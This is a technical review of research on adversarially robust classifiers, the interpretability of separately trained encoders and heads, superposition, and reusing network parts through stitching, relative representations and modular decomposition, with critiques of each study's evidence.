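An adapter is a small trainable module inserted into a frozen network. In *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) used one to make a WideResNet classifier more robust on CIFAR-10. During training, they perturbed the features at an intermediate layer instead of the pixels, so PGD did not have to backpropagate through the early layers. The adapter learns to separate out the parts of the features that stay stable under the perturbation, and only those parts continue to the later layers. Training took 0.44 seconds per batch, compared with 1.86 for standard adversarial training.

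The results depend almost entirely on what the attacker knows:

| Backbone | Clean, before → after | AutoAttack, adapter hidden | AutoAttack, adapter known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% → 93.8% | 92.8% | 2.5% |
| Adversarially trained, with synthetic data | 92.9% → 92.1% | Not given | 72.2% |

Wu and colleagues suggest encrypting the adapter, but then the defence depends on keeping the adapter secret. Even the score against an uninformed attacker may be misleading. In one version, accuracy was 94.3% on clean images and 97.9% on images perturbed by PGD. An attack should not make images easier to classify, so the adapter has probably learned to infer the correct label from the perturbation itself.

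On the adversarially trained backbone, the adapter raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 67.9% to 72.2% but lowered it under PGD from 74.7% to 73.7%. A real gain in robustness should appear under both attacks, so the adapter may only have made AutoAttack less effective. Both versions still use labels in the feature stage, because the backbones and the adapters were trained with them.

### A defence for public encoders

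*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, February 2026) describes ZePAD, a defence against perturbations that attackers prepare on a public encoder without knowing what task it will later be used for. ZePAD uses three encoders, each with its own head. Two are public encoders from different self-supervised methods, which the engineer fine-tunes adversarially with labels. The third learns only from clean local data.

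ZePAD averages the three outputs, giving more weight to confident ones. If m is the highest probability that a head assigns to any class, the head's weight is proportional to m · e^(3(m − 0.5)). A head with m = 0.9 counts about six times as much as one with m = 0.5. The locally trained encoder should be more confident on clean images, and the tuned encoders more confident on perturbed ones.

Lei and colleagues tested the defence on encoders from eleven training methods. On CIFAR-10, with encoders pretrained on the same dataset, average clean accuracy rose slightly, from 93.34% to 93.57%. Accuracy against a perturbation of up to 10/255 prepared on the public encoder rose from 22.41% to 78.27%. For comparison, they cite an earlier fine-tuning defence that raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%.

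The baseline is a single encoder, so part of the gain comes from having three. In a test on animal photographs, combining the encoders without adversarial fine-tuning raised robust accuracy from 35.46% to 59.40%, and fine-tuning then raised it to 74.71%. The tuned encoders also work on new tasks, though less well. On traffic signs, robust accuracy was 74.93% after tuning on traffic signs and 55.00% after tuning on CIFAR-10.

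ZePAD's "white-box" tests are weaker than ordinary white-box tests because the attacker knows which two public encoders the engineer started from, but not the weights of the three finished networks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy in these tests averaged 80.05%, and clean accuracy was 1.94 points below the baseline. An attacker with the finished weights could compute a separate perturbation for each image through all three networks, which would be a much harder test.

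### Dithering for encoders that no one retrains

The least intrusive defence changes the image and leaves the encoder unchanged. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) applies Floyd–Steinberg dithering to images before they reach a frozen DINOv2 encoder. Dithering rounds each colour value to one of a few levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels. With three levels (0, 127.5 and 255), a value of 100 becomes 127.5, and the neighbours together receive the difference of −27.5. If an attacker raises the value to 103, it still becomes 127.5, but the neighbours receive −24.5. Dithering therefore scatters the perturbation and breaks up its pattern, but does not remove it. A blur then smooths the result.

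The table gives classification accuracy on Pascal VOC at 3/255. The attack, SIA, optimises its perturbations to stay effective when the image is changed. The informed version also accounts for the rounding.

| Defence | Clean | SIA | Informed SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89% | 0.39% | – |
| Blur only | 90.83% | 69.72% | 67.37% |
| Three-level dithering | 91.74% | 75.23% | 69.33% |
| Three-level dithering and blur | 90.83% | 79.55% | 77.33% |

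Dithering with blur lowers clean accuracy by four points, and accuracy falls by only about two more points when the attacker is informed. But the informed attack was probably too weak. Rounding has no useful gradient, so Belousov and colleagues let the gradient pass through as if the rounding were absent. They do not describe computing a gradient through the blur, although a blur is a fixed weighted average that an attacker can differentiate exactly. An attack that used this gradient would probably reduce the 67.37% accuracy for blur alone to almost nothing. When the attack applied the rounding at every step, even the undefended encoder kept 91.61% accuracy. Belousov and colleagues report the worst case over several settings, but this result shows how easily the attack fails.

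Dithering keeps the two stages completely separate, because neither the encoder nor the head needs to change. It is also the defence here with the least certain robustness.

### Comparison with the best end-to-end training

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports some of the strongest results for end-to-end adversarial training. It adds a term to the labelled loss that pulls the classifier's features for a perturbed image towards those of a frozen diffusion model. DeACL also trains a robust encoder to match a frozen one, but without labels. The table compares accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255, chosen by attackers who know the whole system.

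| System | Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeACL, frozen, ordinary head | ResNet-18 | 80.17% | 45.31% |
| End-to-end adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 79.86% | 46.19% |
| End-to-end adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| The same, with diffusion targets | WideResNet-34-10 | 89.18% | 57.71% |
| With diffusion targets and 50 million synthetic images | Vision transformer | 95.13% | 72.03% |

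The last row is close to the leaderboard's top score of 73.71% and about 27 points above DeACL. Much of the 27-point gap must come from the larger network and the synthetic images, because DeACL nearly matches end-to-end training on the same ResNet-18. DeACL needs labels only to train the head, so an engineer could train it on the same 50 million images. That experiment would show how much separating feature learning from classification reduces robustness.

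Huang and colleagues also put a linear head on frozen diffusion features. The resulting classifier withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network did, but it was not competitive with adversarial training. On ImageNet, they started from DINOv3 encoders, which learn without labels, and trained the whole network adversarially. Their best model reached 76.30% clean accuracy and 56.42% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Label-free pretraining therefore still contributes to some of the most robust classifiers, but as a starting point for end-to-end training rather than as a frozen feature stage.

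## Whether separately learned features are easier to inspect

Besides robustness, another reason for learning features separately was that people might find the resulting classifier easier to understand. To understand it, they need to know what each feature responds to and how the head turns the features into a decision. Separate training could help with either of these without helping with the other.

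### Pictures of learned weights

A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels, so a picture of its weights shows nearly everything about it. Locally learned weights tend to look like typical images or parts of images, while backpropagated weights look scattered. The contrast is clearest in the CIFAR-10 networks that Krotov and Hopfield trained. The local rule produced areas of continuous colour and backpropagation produced speckle, although neither network had information about which pixels were neighbours.

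The locally learned weights are not copies of training images, because some are negative and pixel values never are. Across the 20 MNIST detectors shown, the weights range from −0.48 to 0.585. One detector picks out a slanted line, another a corner, and another provides evidence for a 7 and against a 0. Some respond to two different digits. Explaining a decision would therefore mean adding up the contributions of many of the 2,000 units, even if each unit's weights form a clear picture.

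The locally learned features look tidier partly because the local rule shrinks weights at blank pixels towards zero. When a pixel is blank, the only term of the rule that still changes the winning unit's weight is −η(w · x)wᵢ. With a learning rate of 0.04 and a total input of 1, a starting weight of 0.3 falls to about 0.005 after 100 wins. Backpropagation changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the pixel's value, so a blank pixel leaves the weight unchanged. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would probably clear the edges of the backpropagated pictures too, so clean edges are weak evidence that labels make features harder to read.

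Units in deeper layers have to be pictured differently. Zhou trained two-layer networks on MNIST and computed how much each pixel raises or lowers the output of a second-layer unit. With the local rule, these pictures were close to zero at the edges of the image. With backpropagation they looked "more random and dispersed". But such a picture is accurate only near the image used to compute it. For example, a unit that outputs |x₁ − x₂| has the gradient (1, −1) when x₁ is larger and (−1, 1) when x₂ is larger, so two pictures of the same unit can be exact opposites. A single picture describes a unit less well when more layers lie below it.

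Another method is to generate an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible. Real images can help people predict a unit's responses better than generated ones do, according to one study cited in *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works on the inner workings of networks.

### Matching units to named concepts

Network dissection, which the survey also covers, replaces the viewer's impression with a score. It needs images in which people have marked concepts such as "dog" or "grass". For each unit and concept, the score is the area where the unit is active and the concept is marked, divided by the area where either is true. If a unit is active on 60 pixels, the dog covers 80, and 40 belong to both, the score is 40/100 = 0.4.

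A much better test than looking at weights would be to apply this method to a supervised and a self-supervised encoder of the same architecture, and to ask people to predict how units in each will respond to new images. Krotov and Hopfield give no such score for their features. The method can only match units to concepts that someone has marked. Räuker and colleagues also warn about polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. A unit that scores well for "dog" may also respond to car wheels.

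### Why unlabelled data cannot settle what the features mean

Features would be easiest to read if they were disentangled, meaning that each one tracked a single property of the scene, such as an object's size. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning such features without labels is impossible unless the method builds in assumptions about both the model and the data.

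An example with two properties shows why. Suppose each image depends on an object's size s and brightness b, which are independent and follow standard normal distributions. One can describe the same images using two other numbers:

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2

Suppose an object's size s and brightness b are independent and follow standard normal distributions. Then u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2 are also independent and follow standard normal distributions. An object with s = 1 and b = 1 has u = 1.41 and v = 0. Increasing only its size to 2 changes both numbers, to u = 2.12 and v = 0.71. A feature that tracks u therefore mixes size and brightness, but unlabelled images alone give no basis for preferring s and b over u and v. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), extends this to any set of two or more independent properties. A second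 description always exists that fits the images equally well, and changing any one of the original properties changes every number in it.

Zhou's rule has this freedom. When a layer has more than one unit, the rule has infinitely many stable solutions, and rotating one of them gives another with the same reconstruction error. The features the units learn therefore depend partly on their random starting weights. Sparse coding removes much of this freedom because it penalizes the sum of the activities. A code of (1, 0) has a penalty of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has a penalty of 1.41. This preference for codes with few active units is a built-in assumption, and it leads to readable features only if a few separate causes produce each image.

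*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, notes that the theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, since real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can use. In the experiments, however, Locatello and colleagues could not identify the well-disentangled models without some supervision, and more disentanglement did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks. These results weaken the idea that features become readable simply because they reflect the data and no particular task.

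### How a linear head divides up a decision

The head is easier to inspect. Because a linear head's score is a weighted sum, every feature has an exact share in the decision. Suppose a positive score means "dog" and a negative one means "cat", and an encoder gives these three features for a photograph:

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ears | 0.5 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
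| Whiskers | 2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Grass | 3.0 | 0.8 | +2.4 |
| Score | | | +1.4 |

The head outputs "dog", and the table shows that without the grass feature's contribution the score would be −1.0 and the output would be "cat". The arithmetic is exact, but the explanation is only as accurate as the feature names. If the feature called "grass" also responds to green carpets, a person will draw the wrong conclusion about why the head output "dog".

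This works for any network whose last layer is linear, including one trained end to end. The practical obstacle is the number of weights. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so its head has about two million weights.

### Sparse heads on frozen features

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, made the head small enough to read. They took a trained network, froze everything below the last layer, and fitted a new linear head to the features using the elastic net, which adds a penalty to the usual loss:

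λ [ (1 − α) · ½ Σ βᵢ² + α Σ |βᵢ| ]

Here the βᵢ are the head's weights, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its two parts. The squared part barely affects a weight that is already near zero. The absolute part pushes small weights toward zero as strongly as large ones, so it sets a weight to exactly zero unless the feature lowers the loss enough to outweigh the penalty. Wong and colleagues first put all features on the same scale, because a feature with large values could otherwise have a large effect with only a small weight.

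The head chosen for each task was the sparsest one within 5% of the best validation accuracy. On ImageNet, about 20 features per class were enough for an accurate head. The table also gives the accuracy when a head is limited to its most heavily weighted features, ten for images and five for text.

| Task | Dense head | Sparse head | Dense, top features only | Sparse, top features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
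| ImageNet | 74.03% | 72.24% | 58.46% | 69.78% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained encoder | 61.23% | 59.99% | 28.99% | 45.82% |
| Ten kinds of scene | 83.30% | 77.40% | 83.60% | 77.40% |
| Sentiment of sentences | 91.51% | 90.37% | 53.10% | 90.37% |
| Toxic comments | 83.33% | 82.47% | 55.35% | 82.33% |

The sparse head was usually one or two points less accurate than the dense head. On sentiment, the dense head did little better than guessing when it used only its five largest weights, so inspecting only those would give a false picture of how the model decides. The scene task is an exception, since the dense head did as well with its top ten features as with all of them, and the sparse head was six points less accurate. But the dense head also reached 81.20% accuracy without its top ten features, so those features don't explain what it relies on.

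Wong and colleagues then tested whether people understood the sparse heads better than the dense ones. Annotators saw pictures of five features that a head uses for some class, along with their weights, but not the name of the class. They chose which of three images the model would consider the best match. Over 1,000 tasks, they were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse head and 35.6% for the dense one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Much of the benefit of sparsity is that five features are about a quarter of what the head uses for a class, rather than a tiny fraction as in the dense head. Both heads used the same encoder, so the improvement came entirely from the head.

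Sparse heads also helped Wong and colleagues find a mistake that accuracy figures had not revealed. Engineers had trained a language model to stop treating mentions of religious and other groups as signs of a toxic comment, but the model now treated them as strong evidence *against* toxicity. Adding the word "christianity" to one toxic sentence lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.49, just under the threshold for toxicity.

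These results support two-stage training in one respect, because freezing the encoder and fitting the head separately lets an engineer choose a head that people can read. The encoders had ordinary supervised training, so this did not require features learned without labels. Pictures of ordinary features were still often hard to understand, so Wong and colleagues used adversarially trained encoders for most of their illustrations.

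### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran the nearest thing to a controlled test of whether training the stages separately makes a classifier more readable. Their encoder predicts concepts that people named in advance, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and their head predicts the answer from those concepts alone. They trained this design in three ways:

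- independent training, in which the encoder learns to predict the concepts and the head learns from the true concepts;
- sequential training, in which the encoder learns first and the head then learns from the encoder's predictions;
- joint training, in which both learn together from the task loss plus λ times the concept loss.

Joint training approaches ordinary end-to-end training as λ approaches zero, and sequential training as λ grows. One task was to identify 200 bird species from photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes. The other was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, using ten clinical signs such as bone spurs. The X-ray results below are root mean square errors. For the end-to-end network, the concept errors come from linear probes fitted after training.

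| Training | Bird species | Bird attributes | X-ray grade | X-ray signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| End to end, without concepts | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 | 0.680 |

Separating the stages lowered accuracy on birds by about four points compared with joint training, and made little or no difference on X-rays. The last row shows that a linear probe could not accurately read these concepts from a network trained only for the task, so the readable features came from training on the concepts directly.

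The bottleneck also lets people correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change the bone spur value and the head will compute a new grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, correcting some of the concepts raised accuracy well above that of the end-to-end network. The bird results probably overstate the benefit, because Koh and colleagues used majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes, so a full set of corrected attributes nearly identifies the species.

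Separate training has its clearest advantage here. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes joint training as giving higher accuracy at first but less benefit from corrections. One likely reason is leakage, in which a concept's value carries information besides the concept. A jointly trained encoder might output 0.7 for "black wings" when it sees a crow and 0.9 when it sees a raven. Both values mean "yes", but the classification head can use the difference to tell the species apart. When a person corrects the value to 1, the head loses that extra information and receives an input it rarely met in training. An independently trained head learns only from true concept values, so correct values match the inputs it was trained on.

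*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) provides only slight direct evidence of leakage. In a simulated cooking game, replacing the concept estimates of jointly trained agents with the true values reduced their performance very slightly. True values should help, so the estimates probably carried extra information, but the agents could also have adapted to errors in their estimates. Sequentially trained agents did about as well as jointly trained ones in the same game.

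All three kinds of training use labelled concepts, so the comparison separates the stages but still uses labels in the feature stage. It needs many more labels, 112 for every bird.

### Superposition

Readability and robustness may be linked through superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A neuron then responds to several unrelated features, which makes it hard to label. An attacker can also exploit the overlap. Suppose each input controls one feature and the attacker can shift every input by 0.05. If a feature overlaps with no others, the attacker can move its measured value by 0.05. If it overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, shifting all their inputs as well can move its measured value by 0.05 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.55.

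*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that the vulnerability of very small networks closely followed the number of features they stored per dimension, but expressed uncertainty about how far this explains attacks on real networks. Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis take the idea further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their small networks compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. A network can tolerate more overlap between features that are rarely active, so Gorton and Lewis could control superposition by changing how often features occur. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where features had formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition.

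In a real network nobody knows the true features, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation from a few of them, much as sparse coding does with images. Among ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, the activations of more robust networks were easier to reconstruct with the same number of active directions. PGD attacks raised the average number of active directions in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many overlapping features.

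In February 2026, Huang and colleagues reported the same pattern in vision transformers. Adding synthetic images to adversarial training made the features easier to reconstruct, and adding targets from a diffusion model made them easier still. Reconstruction error is an indirect measure, though, because activations that vary along fewer directions are easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap. A drop in the number of directions is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because diffusion targets raised the number needed for 99% of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 14 to 42. However, the autoencoders used a different dataset.

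In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training discards non-robust features, leaving fewer to store. In a test with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. This result is less surprising given the size of the attack. In the sparsest setting, the attacker's budget works out to about 0.9, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attack can easily overwhelm it. Elimadi also tested only sparsity levels at which adversarial training was already known to drop more features.

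In other experiments, robust networks did not always store fewer features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count features by how evenly a sparse autoencoder's activity is spread. Four equally active features count as four, but if one has 85% of the activity and the others 5% each, they count as 1.8. With two classes, adversarial training as much as doubled the count. With ten, it cut the count by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the count fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in late ones. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity gain features that help them resist attacks, while networks without it lose some. Fewer features therefore cannot be the only reason robust networks are often easier to interpret.

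A head can have overlapping directions of its own. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that a ResNet-18 for ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from 512 features, so the class weight vectors can't all be perpendicular, however the encoder learned its features. In small networks built to force such overlaps, PGD found almost the same perturbations that Stevinson and colleagues predicted from the weights alone, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can also be vulnerable without it.

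If robustness makes features easier to read, two-stage training does not automatically bring that benefit, because encoders trained without labels need adversarial training as much as supervised ones do.

### Simpler features and smaller circuits

The computation between features may be hard to follow even when the features are clean. Elimadi tested this in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (September 2026), using GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Elimadi trained two copies further on the same billion tokens, perturbing the inputs to one of them. Both copies still got a simple task right more than 99% of the time. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", the model should favour "Mary" over "John".

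The adversarially trained copy had simpler features. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed its activations with 2.65% less error, and 1,196 of the autoencoder's features were active in the task, compared with 1,612 for the ordinary copy. Elimadi then looked for the circuit, the part of the network that does the task, by keeping only the most important of the model's 32,491 internal connections. The other connections received values from a prompt with the names swapped. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right name that remains after this change.

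| Faithfulness required | Connections, ordinary copy | Connections, adversarially trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi tried only certain circuit sizes, so the ties are approximate. The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared with other strengths of adversarial training and with a second text dataset. But at 85%, copies with clearly simpler features needed circuits at least as large as the ordinary copy's. The number of active features therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much of the network a person would have to trace. Even the smaller circuit at 95% has 2,000 connections, for a task that amounts to choosing between two names.

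## Reusing and swapping parts, and the weakness that shared parts create

Engineers can reuse part of a network without being able to interpret it, as long as the part still works in its new place. To recombine networks, they might train new heads on an existing encoder, put a different encoder under an existing head, or join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another.

Adding new heads to one encoder is the easy case. The encoder stays frozen, so training a head for one task cannot disturb the heads for other tasks, and each image passes through the encoder only once. A linear head for ten classes on a ResNet-50 adds only 20,490 weights to the encoder's 23.5 million. Encoders trained with labels can also take new heads, as in the benchmark by Çağatan and colleagues.

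### Why a new encoder does not fit an old head

Swapping the encoder usually fails, even if the new one is as good as the old. Training starts from random weights, and nothing in it fixes which direction among the features stands for what. Suppose two encoders each turn an image into two numbers, and the second encoder's features are the first encoder's features rotated by 90 degrees:

| Image | First encoder | Second encoder |
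|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Dog | (1, 3) | (−3, 1) |

A head trained on the first encoder outputs "cat" when the first number is larger than the second. Given the second encoder's features, the same head outputs "dog" for both images. A new head that outputs "cat" when the two numbers add up to more than zero classifies both images correctly, so the second encoder has lost no information. But training a new head requires labelled data, and an engineer with twenty heads on the old encoder would have to retrain all twenty.

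Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, 2022) found something close to this in a real network. They trained an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it, several times on MNIST with a middle layer of only two numbers. Each run put the digits in different places, but the distances between images stayed about the same. The same freedom to choose different axes made features learned without labels hard to interpret in the example with size and brightness. Labels don't remove that freedom here, because a head trained together with its encoder can adapt to whatever axes the encoder uses.

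### Describing images by their similarity to anchors

Moschella and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing a fixed set of example images, called anchors, and describing every other image by its similarity to them. With an encoder h and anchors a₁ to aₘ, the relative representation of an image x is

r(x) = [ cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(aₘ)) ]

The cosine is 1 when two feature vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling all the features leaves the cosine unchanged. Suppose the first encoder gives two anchors the features (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second encoder then gives them (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The cat's similarities to the two anchors are 0.95 and 0.32 with either encoder, so a head trained on similarities can work with both encoders. The encoders can also have different numbers of features, because the head always receives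 one number per anchor.

A head trained on ordinary features cannot use these similarities, so an engineer has to plan for swapping before training the head. Moschella and colleagues trained heads on the similarities and tested them with encoders that were not used in training. The table below gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, out of 100. The first three rows average over several pairs of text encoders. In the Spanish and Japanese rows, the head was trained only on English reviews, and the anchors were translated reviews. In the last two rows, the head was trained with one vision transformer and tested with another.

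| Task | Ordinary features, own encoder | Ordinary features, new encoder | Relative features, own encoder | Relative features, new encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 91.7 | 21.5 | 88.1 | 75.9 |
| Topic of an encyclopedia entry | 98.6 | 7.0 | 97.4 | 80.5 |
| Positive or negative review | 87.8 | 49.6 | 85.1 | 72.4 |
| The same, Spanish encoder | 91.5 | 43.7 | 90.1 | 82.8 |
| The same, Japanese encoder | 91.5 | 48.7 | 90.1 | 65.7 |
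| CIFAR-100, 20 groups of classes | 93.2 | 6.2 | 91.9 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet | 80.9 | 0.1 | 78.9 | 44.7 |

With ordinary features, the swapped networks did about as well as guessing. Relative features recovered much of the loss on easy tasks but much less on ImageNet, where swapping the encoder lowered the score by 20 to 48 points, depending on the pair. Real encoders evidently differ by more than a rotation, so training a new linear head on the new encoder is the better choice when labels are available. Relative features are most useful when labels are unavailable, as with reviews in a language for which nobody has collected ratings. The encyclopedia result also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 points.

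*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, a 2026 thesis, builds on this method. It collects later work by the same group, including a way to combine separately trained image and text models without further training.

### Joining halves of different networks

If some training is acceptable, a small layer can learn to translate between two networks. In model stitching, an engineer takes the early layers of one network and the later layers of another, freezes both, and trains only a simple layer between them. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used this method in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) to test whether different networks learn similar features. For convolutional networks, their stitching layer computes each output channel as a weighted sum of the input channels, with the same weights at every position in the image. It can undo a rotation or reordering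 of the features, but not much more. Without this layer, swapping halves would fail even between two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons.

The stitching penalty is the error of the joined network minus the error of the network that supplied the later layers. Bansal and colleagues joined pairs of CIFAR-10 networks trained in the same way from different random weights, and the penalty was at most three percentage points at every joining point they tested.

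Bansal and colleagues then joined networks trained with and without labels. The early layers came from ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with SimCLR, SwAV or DINO, and the later layers from an ordinary supervised ResNet-50. They did not fine-tune the self-supervised encoders, so labels had not influenced any of the early layers. The penalty was at most about five points on ImageNet, and at most three in a similar test with SimCLR on CIFAR-10. When the early layers came from an untrained network, the penalty was large, especially when the join was late in the network, so the stitching layer was not simply learning the task by itself.

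Better early layers also improved weaker networks. When early layers trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images replaced those of a network trained on 10,000, the network's error fell. In another test, early layers from a network trained only to tell animals from objects worked as well as layers trained on all ten classes, up to about halfway through the network.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that successful networks learn similar features, whether or not they use labels. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that a successful join shows this. Balogh and Jelasity joined layers within a single network, where each layer should match itself best. When they trained the stitching layer to raise accuracy, as Bansal and colleagues did, a layer of a ResNet-18 matched itself best only 64% of the time, and a layer of a small vision transformer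 only 24%. The trained stitching layer tends to produce features that lead to the right answer but are unlike any that the later layers normally receive. When they instead fitted the stitching layer to reproduce the later network's usual features, every layer matched itself best.

Networks that rely on different cues can also be compatible in this sense. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) propose a stricter test in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. Starting from noise, they generate images that produce almost the same features in the first network as real photographs do, and they train the stitching layer on those images. The stitched network performs less well if the second network responds to something in the photographs that the first ignores. By this test, adversarially trained and ordinary networks are less alike than earlier stitching experiments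 suggested. A low stitching penalty is therefore weak evidence that two networks share fragile features, although it is good evidence that an engineer can combine them with little loss of accuracy.

### Stitching large pretrained encoders

Joining large public encoders takes more care. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined DINOv2, which learned from images alone, with SigLIP 2, which also learned from text that accompanied its images, to classify satellite photographs. Both encoders have 24 layers. When they joined the networks after the second layer and trained the stitching layer only on the labels, accuracy was 25.1%, far below that of a linear probe on either encoder (46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP 2). The training signal had to pass back through 22 frozen layers to reach the stitching layer. Accuracy rose to 51.7%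 when they first trained the stitching layer, without labels, to reproduce the final features of the network that supplied the later layers.

Joins near the top worked much better:

| Layers 1 to 22 from | Remaining layers from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | DINOv2 | 69.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | SigLIP 2 | 68.9% |
| DINOv2 | SigLIP 2 | 71.8% |
| SigLIP 2 | DINOv2 | 72.2% |

In the first two rows, Mai and colleagues inserted the same trainable layer into a single encoder as a control. Combining two encoders adds about two points over this control, so most of the improvement over a linear probe comes from the added layer. When CLIP, an older encoder trained on images and captions, supplied the early layers, the joined network performed worse than the stronger encoder that supplied the later layers. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weak encoder discards information that later layers cannot recover,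 which agrees with the theory of fixed features.

The stitching layer can also be reusable. Mai and colleagues trained one on 1.1 million general images and tested it on satellite photographs and animal species. With a linear probe on top, its accuracy was either higher than that of a layer trained on the task's own images or within a point of it.

### Splitting a trained network into modules

Engineers can also look for reusable parts inside a single trained network. *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026) summarises a software engineering group's work on this since 2020. The group splits a trained classifier into one module per class. A module can replace another, or move to a different classifier, without retraining, and the modules together match the original network's accuracy. The group later extended the method to convolutional networks and to translation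 networks, where a new language can be added as a module.

Accuracy is a weak test of whether the modules are really separate. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, set three conditions for a split into one part per class:

- On the fifth of inputs where the original network is least decided between classes, the parts together may disagree with it at most 10% of the time.
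- Any two parts may share at most half of the units that either of them uses.
- Each part must leave out at least 30% of the original units.

They kept the original weights and learned, for each class, which half of the units to remove. The remaining units form that class's part, and the output is the class whose part gives the highest score. A small version of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, met all three conditions. Its parts disagreed with the original model on 5.2% of the borderline inputs, and no two parts shared more than 36% of their units. The same model fine-tuned to sort news stories into four topics failed, with 21.3% disagreement. A ResNet-34 and a vision transformer also failed on CIFAR-10, because their parts either overlapped almost completely or changed too many of the original decisions.

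Agreement with the original model is, on its own, weak evidence that a method has found distinct parts. One comparison method produced parts that disagreed with the original BERT on only 1% of borderline inputs, but some pairs of parts shared 99.4% of what they used, so the method had essentially made the same smaller network repeatedly.

Lee and colleagues conclude that language models can be split in this way and image models cannot. That conclusion is too broad, because the split succeeded on only one of two language tasks and they tested only one image dataset. In the successful split, each of the fourteen parts has half as many units as the original network, so together they have seven times as many. The split is therefore useful for replacing or checking one part at a time, but it does not reduce the total size for an engineer who wants all fourteen.

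### What reuse owes to two-stage training

None of these swaps, joins and splits required features learned without labels. Supervised networks can exchange halves with each other and with self-supervised networks, and Lee and colleagues split classifiers already trained on labels. Moschella and colleagues also swapped halves between autoencoders whose encoder and decoder had learned together, which shows that relative features do not require separate training. Swapping raised the average reconstruction error from 1.58 to 100.56 with ordinary features, but only from 2.78 to 8.16 with relative features.

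Sharing one encoder among many heads depends on freezing it. Fine-tuning the encoder for one task changes the features that every other head receives, as in the rotation example. An engineer who shares the encoder therefore gives up the higher accuracy that fine-tuning a separate copy for each task would bring. Label-free training makes the frozen features somewhat more useful for new tasks, but the heads can share those features because the encoder is frozen.

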